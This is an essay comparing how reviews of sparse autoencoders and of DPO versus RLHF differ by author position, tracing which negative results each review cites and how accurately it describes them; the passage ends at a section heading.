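# Who writes the reviews in AI alignment: method developers, company researchers and outside critics

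## What a subfield review does and who writes it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Its subfields include mechanistic interpretability (the study of neural networks' internal computations) and preference learning (training models on human judgements of their output). A subfield review is a paper, report or long post that summarizes and judges the research on one technique or problem. The people best placed to write one often invented the technique, depend on it in their own work, or work for a company with an interest in it. Readers therefore have reason to ask whether the author's position affects the review, especially its treatment of competing techniques and unfavourable results.

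Newcomers use a review to learn a subfield's vocabulary, what to read and which problems are open. Funders use it to find work that deserves money. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put together one of the larger interpretability reviews for the funder Schmidt Sciences. Policymakers are the furthest from the original studies and the least able to check a summary. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, Stephen Casper (2024) complained about a policy memo that discussed the "black box" problem of AI and claimed that recent advances "have resolved this issue". Commenters on his post blamed the venture capital firm a16z for the falsehood. Casper replied that sweeping claims by the researchers had probably contributed to it.

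### Four techniques that reviewers disagree about

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains a version that turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = M^{T}c$. Training minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. Training uses no concept labels.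 A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it. *Towards monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, splits a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is in French. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and turns the sum into a probability. The researcher must know beforehand what to look for and supply labelled examples. *Llama Scope* (2024), a paper on a large set of SAEs, observes that linear probing and the usual argument for SAEs both assume that models represent features linearly. Probes and SAEs are rival methods for detecting a known property, but an SAE, unlike a probe, can also find a concept that no one thought to label.

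In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model is the weak point because the language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

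Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a setting for how closely the model should stay to the copy. In effect, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF and competes with it for the same job.

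Disputes over such techniques are usually about the baseline, the simpler or established method that a technique must beat to show its worth. Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability of their SAE features with that of the model's own activation dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE features did far better in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they improved only minimally on the alternatives. A negative result is a study in which a technique does no better than its baseline or fails at its stated purpose, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a result counts as negative.

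### The five decisions

The writer of a review decides what to cover, how to search for and sort it, how much weight to give each result, and what to recommend. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, documents all of these choices, so one can trace how each affects readers' understanding of the research.

The survey covers SAEs for language models, with some extensions to speech and images. It leaves out other interpretability methods, except for linear probes, which it includes only for comparison. A reader can learn how SAEs fare against probes in particular studies, but very little about the state of research on probes.

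They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology (a database of language-processing papers) for terms such as "sparse autoencoders", "dictionary learning" and "activation steering". They looked mainly at conference proceedings from 2024 to 2026, with a cutoff of 12 October 2026. They collected 199 records, merged five duplicate pairs, and kept 138 of the remaining 194. This kind of search suits a field that publishes at conferences, but alignment researchers also publish on company websites and forums. Anyone who does not already read those sites can easily miss a failed experiment that exists only as a blog post.

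How a review classifies studies affects how much evidence there seems to be. Lamsiyah and colleagues labelled every study by how it builds its dictionary, what it does with the features and which language task it serves. Eight studies count as work on linguistic structure if each is listed only under its main topic, and fifteen do if secondary roles are included. The reviewers also distinguished tests they had not extracted from a paper from tests the original researchers said they had not run. They treated neither as a negative result, though a less careful reviewer could have used the missing results as evidence for either side.

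They wrote a scale for weighing results, from weak to stronger evidence. If someone claims that an SAE feature predicts a property, a correlation on the training data is weak support, success on held-out data against a relevant baseline is moderate, and stronger support requires matched supervision and checks for data leakage. The scale still leaves room for judgement, as one comparison shows. In CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering a model toward a chosen output language, directions computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and directions computed from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues accepted that the raw-activation pipeline had won but declined to name the SAE as the cause, because the two pipelines differed in the available layers and in how researchers had selected the settings. A reviewer hostile to SAEs could have reported only the scores, and a friendly one could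 have left out the comparison as confounded. Reviewers also weigh sources by their status. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes in its reference list which preprints and institutional reports have not passed peer review.

Busy readers remember a review's recommendations. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. To control a model's output, they advise trying directions computed directly from activations before using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They find the case for SAEs stronger when a reusable vocabulary of features helps discovery or comparison across many questions.

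In a narrative review, the authors make these decisions as they go and need not report them. A systematic review requires its authors to state in advance how they will search for, select and judge studies. This matters for the question of authorship because they set the rules before they know which results they will include. Medical researchers have reporting standards for systematic reviews, among them PRISMA, a minimum list of items to disclose. The review by Lamsiyah and colleagues falls between the two types. They published their search, codebook and selection decisions, so a reader can check them, but they describe no protocol fixed beforehand. Even with a strict protocol, the authors choose the review's scope.

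### Author positions, and how they overlap

A method developer invented a technique or published a main variant of it. A regular user has published work that depends on the technique but did not invent it. Both are practitioners. A review is company-affiliated if staff of a company that builds AI models wrote or led it. An outside critic has no published stake in the technique and argues against it or doubts it.

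Real author lists are more mixed than this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from universities, non-profits and companies, and between them they fill every position. The lead author, Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, co-authored Cunningham and colleagues' early SAE paper. Joshua Batson of Anthropic was a core contributor to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), the research paper behind the company's 2023 announcement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-authored work on two SAE variants, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Batson and Nanda are therefore both method developers and company staff. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research co-authored a study of absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases where it should, because a more specialized feature activates instead. That paper makes him a regular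 user who found a problem. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University helped to develop concept activation vectors, which are closely related to linear probes, so he has a stake in the rival approach.

Casper, of MIT, complained about the policy memo in a post responding to a larger SAE paper that Anthropic had just released. Batson and Jack Lindsey, both later his co-authors, had worked on that paper. Casper called its experiments brilliant but wrote that it relied on cherry-picked examples, and in the discussion below the post he objected that its edits to the model's behaviour had no baseline. He also wondered whether the company's programme was "safety washing", though he did not think SAE research entirely misguided. He is as clear a critic as anyone on the list, but "outside" describes him only loosely because he co-wrote a review led by an SAE developer.

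With 29 authors, it is hard to tell whose judgement a given paragraph reflects. Apollo Research synthesized their views, with the caveat that the text does not necessarily reflect any one author's view. The practical solution is to classify a review by the people who led it, here Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, both of Apollo Research, and to treat the other authors as a possible check on them. Five of the 29 list Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, too few to make the review company-affiliated under that rule.

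Researchers' positions also change over time. Mengnan Du co-authored *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and is also a co-author of AdaptiveK, an SAE variant in the 2026 conference proceedings, so whether he counts as a developer depends on the year. Interpretability researchers joke about rival camps. According to the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a comic rap on a Stanford University website, the song is about an imagined feud between advocates of SAEs and advocates of causal methods. Listeners have to recognize the sides to get the joke, but the song is not evidence that anyone writes a biased review.

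### Two hypotheses

Authorship could matter because practitioners know more. Someone who has trained dozens of SAEs has seen their faults first-hand and knows when each one appears. If this knowledge is the main influence on reviews, practitioners will list more failure modes than outsiders do and describe them more accurately, including the conditions under which they occur. They will write that a feature can fail to activate even when the information is present, or that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's behavior even before anyone edits a feature. Outsiders will miss such problems, or repeat a headline result without describing the setting that produced it.

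Who writes a review could also matter because of researcher allegiance, which is a researcher's prior commitment to one of the methods under comparison. If allegiance is the main influence, practitioners will leave out rival methods, negative results and failed replications, which are repeats of earlier studies that do not reproduce the original finding. They can do this without being dishonest, because people remember the papers that their colleagues discuss and feel that a result against their own method needs closer scrutiny than a result in its favour. The inventor of a rival method also has an allegiance, and so may a critic who has publicly doubted the technique for years.

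Both hypotheses can be true of the same author, because limitations differ in what they threaten. A better SAE might repair a defect such as absorption, and a long list of such defects reads as a research agenda. But if a probe that takes little compute outperforms the SAE, it may not be worth building the SAE at all. A practitioner could be the best available guide to repairable defects and a poor guide to these defeats, and a plain count of the limitations in each review would then make practitioners look candid while missing what they left out. The 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, an original study rather than a review, partly fits this pattern. They reported openly that their method's advantage faded in later layers, but they included no supervised probe among the baselines for their interpretability scores. The omission has an innocent explanation, since they wanted to find features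 without labels.

An expert may leave out a negative result because she knows that the experiment was flawed, but readers can't tell this from the omission alone. Her reason is clear if she instead cites the result and explains the flaw, as Lamsiyah and colleagues did with the steering scores. The most informative way to compare reviews is therefore to take one negative result that was public before several of them appeared, and check whether each reviewer mentions it, how accurately they describe it, and what they conclude from it.

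### What can mimic an effect of authorship

The date of last revision is the easiest confounder to overlook. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues included, 66 are dated 2026 in the version they cite, whereas Sharkey and colleagues published their journal version in September 2025. Some of those 66 studies had circulated earlier as preprints, but most of the difference in coverage between two such reviews could come from when each was last substantively revised, which can be earlier than its publication date.

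Page limits have a similar effect, because authors cut caveats and less prominent competing methods first when space runs short, whatever their views. The reference list of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* contains page numbers up to 80, while Lamsiyah and colleagues moved their extended comparisons into appendices.

Experience is harder to separate from position, because practitioners have usually spent longer with the technique. If a veteran developer writes a better review than a doctoral student from outside the subfield, the review may be better mostly because of the developer's years of general reading, with little contribution from the technique itself. The fair comparison is between the developer and an equally experienced researcher who works on something else.

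Scope is the most troublesome confounder when comparing reviews for the effect of allegiance. Sharkey and colleagues gave probes their own section, as one would expect in a review of interpretability as a whole. A review limited to SAEs will leave out the wider probe literature because of its scope. But authors choose that scope, and a person committed to SAEs is more likely to propose a review of SAEs than a review of ways to detect deception in a model, in which SAEs would be one candidate among several. Comparing only reviews of equal scope removes this confounder, but may also remove part of the effect of allegiance.

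## Sparse autoencoder reviews compared on the same negative results

Between October 2024 and February 2026, researchers published several negative results about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). People with different stakes in the technique reviewed it over roughly the same period, so we can check which of these results each review mentions and whether it describes them correctly. Lee Sharkey, who led one of the reviews, is one of the inventors of SAEs for language models. Dong Shu, Xuansheng Wu and their co-authors, who wrote *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, regularly use SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues have no obvious stake in the technique.

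### What the negative studies found

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, posted results on whether SAEs help with a practical task: detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the user has added a jailbreak (text designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse). They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on this out-of-distribution set, because a linear probe uses every entry of an activation and can fit accidental patterns in the training data, while a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer opportunities to do so.

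The linear probes outperformed the classifiers built on SAE features. The team scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. One that used about 20 features fitted the training set and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse out of distribution. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. The team calls the out-of-distribution performance "distinctly worse" in the opening summary, but in the detailed results it describes a small remaining gap once the classifier has five or more features.

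The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on ordinary test data, and 0.048 lower out of distribution. The SAE had evidently lost information that the probes need mainly when the data change.

SAEs did help in one respect, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues before the main comparison, which also kept the linear probes from learning them. They acknowledged that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage. They also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should outperform the probes, since harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts. They still gave basic SAE research a lower priority, citing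 similar negative results from other groups, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of the same comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. In Smith and colleagues' summary, classifiers built on SAE features rarely beat the alternatives across a wide range of datasets, and did so mainly when the labels were badly corrupted and perhaps when data were scarce. The paper also weakened two arguments for SAEs. Simpler methods could find the same spurious correlations in a dataset, and although SAE classifiers sometimes gained from pooling information across a whole prompt, they did not consistently beat a probe that learns which words to attend to. Kantamneni, Engels, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had been much more positive a few months earlier, in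 a November 2024 forum post titled *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!*

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for SAE features measure anything a model has learned. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and scored the features automatically. In this procedure, a model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and the score reflects how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Features from random and trained transformers often had similar scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude only that, in several of the tested settings, these average scores do not distinguish learned computation from structure present without training. A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input text, so the result undermines a standard kind of evidence for SAEs but does not show that features from trained models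 are meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues (February 2026) built synthetic data from features they chose, so that they could count how many an SAE found, and it recovered 9% of them. They also fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and these versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on common tests. The 9% needs careful interpretation, because recovery rates on synthetic data vary widely with the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment, with 128 true features, on an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, but in this experiment the SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features when the number was 20 and 23.4% when it was 50.

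Many of these negative results came from people who had built SAEs. Seven of the eight researchers on the DeepMind post had co-written the 2024 paper that introduced gated SAEs, a widely used variant, and the team had released a large public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the ICML paper. Allegiance to the method did not stop these developers from running a fair test or publishing negative results. It is harder to tell whether it affected how they published. The DeepMind team did not consider its results a good fit for a paper, so it wrote them up as informal "snippets", a format that made them easier for reviewers to miss.

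### A review led by an SAE inventor

Sharkey's stake in SAEs goes beyond one early paper. He posted *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* with Dan Braun and Beren Millidge in December 2022, well before Anthropic's first paper on SAEs. He later co-wrote *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which introduced another SAE variant.

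Most of the section on SAEs in the January 2025 version of Sharkey and colleagues' review is a list of eight faults. The most striking numbers measure how much worse a model performs when an SAE's output replaces its activations. When researchers at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with an SAE that had 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In the much smaller GPT-2, the same kind of replacement reduced performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on data for the task and by 40% when it was trained on general text. A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but at the extreme it has one feature for every data point and explains nothing. Part of the error can also be predicted from the original activation, so SAEs may be missing something systematic.

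SAEs have other faults. They typically have more parameters than the layers they analyse, which increases the compute they need. They assume that features are linear, which is false for some concepts in some models. SAE training also uses sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, and this proxy fails under optimisation pressure, causing absorption and splitting broad features into narrow ones. SAEs don't explain how features are arranged relative to one another, and it is unclear how to apply them to representations spread over several attention heads or layers. They decompose a network's activations but don't explain the mechanisms that produce them. Finally, a researcher looking for a particular concept will usually find no small set of features that captures it.

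Sharkey and colleagues' list of problems with SAEs is candid and expert, and Smith and colleagues refer readers to it for further problems. Sharkey and colleagues also draw distinctions that outsiders easily miss, noting, for example, that researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a problem.

Sharkey and colleagues give less attention to comparisons with rival methods. The last fault on their list, a missing concept, is the closest to a case of an SAE losing to another method, but they do not mention that a linear probe might find the concept. They offer several explanations, including that the model does not use the concept and the SAE is working as intended. The only study by Kantamneni's group in the passage is the November 2024 post, which they cite for a success in which a single feature judged whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the dataset's official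 labels. Smith and colleagues describe the same feature as about as accurate as the labels, and attribute this to noise in the labels.

These gaps were unavoidable in January 2025, because neither the ICML paper nor the DeepMind post had appeared. Sharkey and colleagues updated the journal version of September 2025 with work from that year, including an Anthropic paper on circuit tracing from March, the same month as the DeepMind post. But the list of eight faults is almost unchanged, and the section on SAEs cites neither the DeepMind post nor Heap and colleagues. The only work by Kantamneni's group in the reference list is still the November 2024 post.

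The team as a whole must have known about the negative results, since Nanda and Arthur Conmy, two of the review's co-authors, had also written the DeepMind post, and Nanda had worked on the ICML paper too. Apollo Research, which led the review, had itself found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, as Smith and colleagues mention. The section on SAEs leaves that out as well. Allegiance could explain the omissions, but so could the way people revise a long paper for a journal. They answer the referees and add references they happen to have at hand, and with 29 authors, each may assume that someone else is checking the section on SAEs.

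The treatment of linear probes has the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes are at considerable risk of picking up spurious correlations, and they advise researchers to test them on out-of-distribution data. Smith and colleagues ran such a test, and their probe passed almost perfectly. The September version repeats the warning but omits this result. Elsewhere in that version, Sharkey and colleagues concede that interpretability methods do not currently outperform baselines that ignore a model's internals. This important admission does not cover the finding that probes outperformed sparse autoencoders, because probes also read a model's internals, and Sharkey and colleagues classify them as an interpretability method.

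The September version adds a recommendation to explore very different ways to take networks apart, such as decomposing a network's parameters, for which it cites a 2025 paper by Braun, Sharkey and others. It claims that such approaches avoid many of the problems of SAEs but lists no problems with the approaches themselves. The new method is meant to fix one of the eight faults, that SAEs decompose activations instead of mechanisms. A developer who has moved on to a successor can more easily be frank about the older technique, so readers should look for allegiance in the account of the successor.

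### A review by regular users

Shu, Wu and colleagues are more favourable from the start. The abstract of *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* twice calls SAEs promising and concludes that they remain valuable tools despite unsolved difficulties with implementation and scaling. The history section describes steady progress from single neurons to small models and then to large commercial ones, and ends with growing adoption. They write that SAEs turn the overlapping signals of neurons into "a set of clean, monosemantic features", which each stand for one concept. Smith and colleagues, who had trained far more SAEs than most, wrote that the features active on an arbitrary sentence in a public feature browser do not seem to match crisp explanations.

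The survey discusses defects in SAEs as reasons for new designs. For instance, it explains that the usual sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly each feature is active, and that gated SAEs correct this by deciding separately which features are active and how strongly. Its overview lists thirteen variants, six with a changed architecture and seven with a changed training method. A newcomer will learn a lot about how to build a better SAE, but might never ask whether some other tool would do the job.

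The September 2025 version of the survey cites its team's own SAE papers, but not Kantamneni and colleagues, Heap and colleagues, the DeepMind post, or AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did poorly at steering models. It does cite Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who found that classifiers built on SAE features did well. The reader therefore sees the favourable side of an active dispute, with no indication that there is another side.

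Reviewers who use a technique daily should at least describe it accurately, but this review does so only in part. Its technical descriptions of individual SAE types are clear and careful, but its history contains slips that a specialist would notice. It attributes the features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet to "certain neurons", although the point of that work was that they were SAE features, not neurons. It also credits Anthropic with the first SAEs for language models, in late 2023, but cites Cunningham and colleagues, a separate group, in support.

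The reviews give different origins for SAEs, and the differences correspond to their authors' positions. Sharkey and colleagues include Sharkey's own December 2022 post among the early work, while Lamsiyah and colleagues go back to a 2018 paper on sparse sentence embeddings. Neither starting point is a misrepresentation, but authors' familiarity with particular work can easily influence even a short history.

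### A critical survey from outside

Lamsiyah and colleagues work at the University of Luxembourg. None of them is the first author on any SAE design in their section on dictionary design, which covers more than twenty papers. They are probably outsiders to SAE development, though they may have co-authored one of the designs. They also find uses for the technique, so they are not outside critics.

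They cite Kantamneni and colleagues, Heap and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues, and relate the three by distinguishing four claims that someone might make for an SAE: that it recovers the true features, that its features have clear meanings, that those features are part of the model's computation, and that they are useful for a task. The 9% figure from Korznikov and colleagues concerns recovery. Heap and colleagues tested a measure of meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues tested usefulness, and only for prediction. Evidence for or against one claim does not settle the others. This distinction corrects both enthusiasts who infer from a successful application that the features are part of the model's computation and sceptics who treat every negative result as evidence against SAEs as a whole.

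The best example is how Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the classification dispute. Gallifant and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with a baseline that used only the activation at the last word of a text. An SAE classifier that pools information from every word uses more of the text, so part of its advantage might come from pooling rather than from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues added baselines that pooled the original activations across the whole text, and the SAEs' advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a better baseline reduced the SAE's lead within Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. But they don't conclude that Gallifant and colleagues had chosen a weak baseline, because both studies looked at pooling and the two also differed in models, data, feature selection and classifiers.

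They take similar care with experiments that edit features. Suppose that an SAE reconstructs an activation $h$ as $b + Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the features, with an error $e = h - (b + Dz)$. A researcher who changes $z$ to $z'$ and feeds $b + Dz'$ back into the model has also deleted $e$, so any damage could come from the edit or from the missing error. The alternative is

$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

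which keeps the error and changes only the chosen features. A reviewer who overlooks this could blame the features for damage that the reconstruction caused.

Distance from the field also has disadvantages. Lamsiyah and colleagues present an experiment by Makelov and colleagues as a clear counterexample to the common inference that a successful edit shows how a model normally works. In the experiment, an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Sharkey and colleagues cite the same research but add that Wu and colleagues contested it. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not mention the dispute in their main-text discussion. The expertise hypothesis predicts that people inside the field will know about such objections.

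The outsiders are also gentler than some developers. They mostly draw conclusions about particular comparisons and rarely judge the technique as a whole. Smith and colleagues, who had years of their own work at stake, wrote that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability and that the research community has probably put too much into them. A funder would learn more from that judgement than from several pages of carefully limited findings, though the judgement rests on fewer studies.

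### One unlearning paper in four accounts

Farrell, Lau and Conmy published *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* in October 2024, before any of the three reviews, so it is the best case for comparing the reviews' accuracy. Unlearning means removing a piece of knowledge or a capability from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Farrell and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small models in Google's Gemma family and used multiple-choice questions to test what knowledge remained.

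They first looked for SAE features related to biology. Switching these features off had little effect, so they set each feature to a negative value whenever it became active. Doing this to one feature at a time made the model fail some of the biology questions and did little damage in other subjects. To remove several topics, they had to change several features at once. The side effects were then similar to, or larger than, those of representation misdirection for unlearning, an existing method that fine-tunes the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless. They concluded that SAEs or the methods for editing their features would have to improve before the approach could match fine-tuning.

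Shu and colleagues wrongly credit the paper with fewer side effects than existing techniques. The paper reports small side effects for single features, which a hurried reader could easily misread as smaller than those of the alternatives, but it found more side effects than an existing technique when it compared the two directly.

Lamsiyah and colleagues call the results for several topics mixed. This is defensible, since the edits did remove more than one topic, but a little generous, because the edits at best matched the established method.

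Smith and colleagues are right to list the paper among the negative results for SAEs, because the SAE edits did no better than the established method. Their one-word description leaves out the single-feature success. But they also note that the experiment became part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, so they did not treat it simply as a failure.

Sharkey and colleagues cite the paper twice. They cite it once for the claim that unlearning methods which edit activations have not yet produced competitive results, which is accurate. They also cite it as evidence that SAE features do not quite match human concepts, which is a reasonable inference from the need to combine several features.

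The developers described this negative result more accurately than the regular users did. A simpler explanation than general expertise is that Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper, the DeepMind post and Sharkey and colleagues' review. A review is unlikely to get a study wrong when someone who ran the study is reading the drafts. Large author lists with many practitioners have this advantage, but only for studies by people in the group.

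| Negative study | Sharkey and colleagues, September 2025 | Shu and colleagues, September 2025 | Lamsiyah and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, October 2024 | Cited twice, both times as negative | Cited as a success | Multi-topic results called mixed |
| Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | Not in the section on SAEs | Not cited | Cited, with a limited conclusion |
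| Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | Only the group's earlier, positive post | Not cited | Cited and compared with Gallifant and colleagues |
| DeepMind post, March 2025 | Not in the section on SAEs | Not cited | Not in the discussion of probes |
| Korznikov and colleagues, February 2026 | Appeared too late | Appeared too late | Cited |

### An earlier case: Belinkov on probes

Practitioners can write severe reviews of their own tools. By 2017, Yonatan Belinkov and his colleagues were using probing classifiers to study what translation models learn about grammar. In 2022 he published *Probing Classifiers: Promises, Shortcomings, and Advances*, a critical review of the method, in *Computational Linguistics*.

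His main objection is that a classifier can read a property, such as the tense of a verb, from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. A powerful enough classifier may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned, so a high score means little without a baseline. Researchers therefore need controls, such as a task with arbitrary labels that only memorization can solve, and experiments that change the representation to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

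Sharkey and colleagues repeat these criticisms, citing Belinkov for both of their main challenges to probes: probes need carefully chosen data, and the correlations they find may not be causal. Sharkey, an inventor of SAEs, thus led a review that drew its case against probes, a rival method, from a researcher who uses them. Belinkov later co-wrote a paper on circuits made of SAE features, so his work now depends on both methods.

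Belinkov wrote under easier conditions than the SAE reviewers. Language researchers had been using probes since about 2015, and others had already published most of the objections he collected, so a practitioner who ignored them in 2022 would have looked uninformed. The SAE reviews of 2025 came out when the main negative results were only months old and nobody yet knew how much they mattered. Belinkov's review shows that someone who uses a technique can still review it critically, but it is weak evidence of how often practitioners do so, partly because people tend to remember famous critical reviews.

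### How far publication dates explain the differences

Publication dates fully explain one row of the table, since nobody could have cited Korznikov and colleagues in 2025. They may explain most of three others. Shu and colleagues first posted their survey in March 2025, when the ICML paper was a few weeks old and the DeepMind post had not appeared. They were still adding recent material at about that time, since the introduction cites Grok-3, a model from February 2025. The version discussed here is from September, so they had half a year to add the negative studies, but many people revise a survey only to satisfy referees. Lamsiyah and colleagues had about twenty months after the ICML paper first appeared, and by then anyone who searched the conference proceedings would have found it.

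The unlearning paper is the only one without this problem, because all three teams had access to it. Two of the reviews came out in the same month, September 2025, and practitioners led both. Therefore, neither the date nor a simple divide between practitioners and outsiders can explain why one account of the paper is accurate and another is not.

Comparing these two reviews on the other studies gives a different answer. A developer-led team and a team of regular users both left out the ICML paper, and neither discussed the DeepMind post or Heap and colleagues in its account of SAEs. These omissions are equally consistent with practitioners overlooking results in which rival methods beat their own and with reviews in a fast-moving field running about a year behind. The third review can't show which explanation is right, because it differs from the other two in both authorship and date.

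The purpose of each review also affects what it covers. Sharkey and colleagues set out to list open problems, so they had to discuss faults. Shu and colleagues wrote an introduction for people who want to use SAEs, and they mention page limits as a reason for keeping the history short. Lamsiyah and colleagues promised a critical survey and wanted to explain why studies disagree, so they looked for conflicting results. These purposes probably explain some of the differences between the reviews, but each team chose its own purpose, just as it chose its scope.

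One review for each type of author is too few to separate the effect of a team's position from the effects of its size, its members' habits or the review's date. A better comparison would need several reviews by developers and several by people with no stake, all with the same scope and last revised within a few months of one another. SAE research does not yet have enough reviews for that. The comparison would also need different evidence on failed replications, because none of the five negative studies repeats an earlier experiment.

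## Preference-learning reviews compared on a disputed result

Several kinds of reviewer have written about the dispute over whether direct preference optimization (DPO) works as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2023, DPO's inventors claimed that it works at least as well and takes far less effort. In 2024, two other teams compared DPO with RLHF that used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, and found that PPO performed better.

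### Two routes to the same objective

Once RLHF has its reward model $r_\phi$, it trains the language model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The KL term is the penalty for drifting away from the reference copy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, the best model under this objective satisfies

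$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The usual loss for fitting a reward model, $-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$, contains only the difference between the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the log-ratios in place of the rewards gives the DPO loss.

In theory, PPO and DPO are meant to produce the same model, but PPO learns from new answers that the model writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The dispute is about how much performance is lost because of this difference.

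### The inventors' evidence

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, a small model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the original model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In the second task, models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, each at its best sampling setting. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which were not in the training data, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO.

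The dialogue test is weaker evidence. The team could not get a PPO model trained by someone else to outperform an untuned base model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better. The paper explains this, but the abstract just lists dialogue among the tasks on which DPO matches or improves on existing methods. Anyone who cites the abstract will count the dialogue result as a comparison with a working PPO model.

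### The unfavourable comparisons

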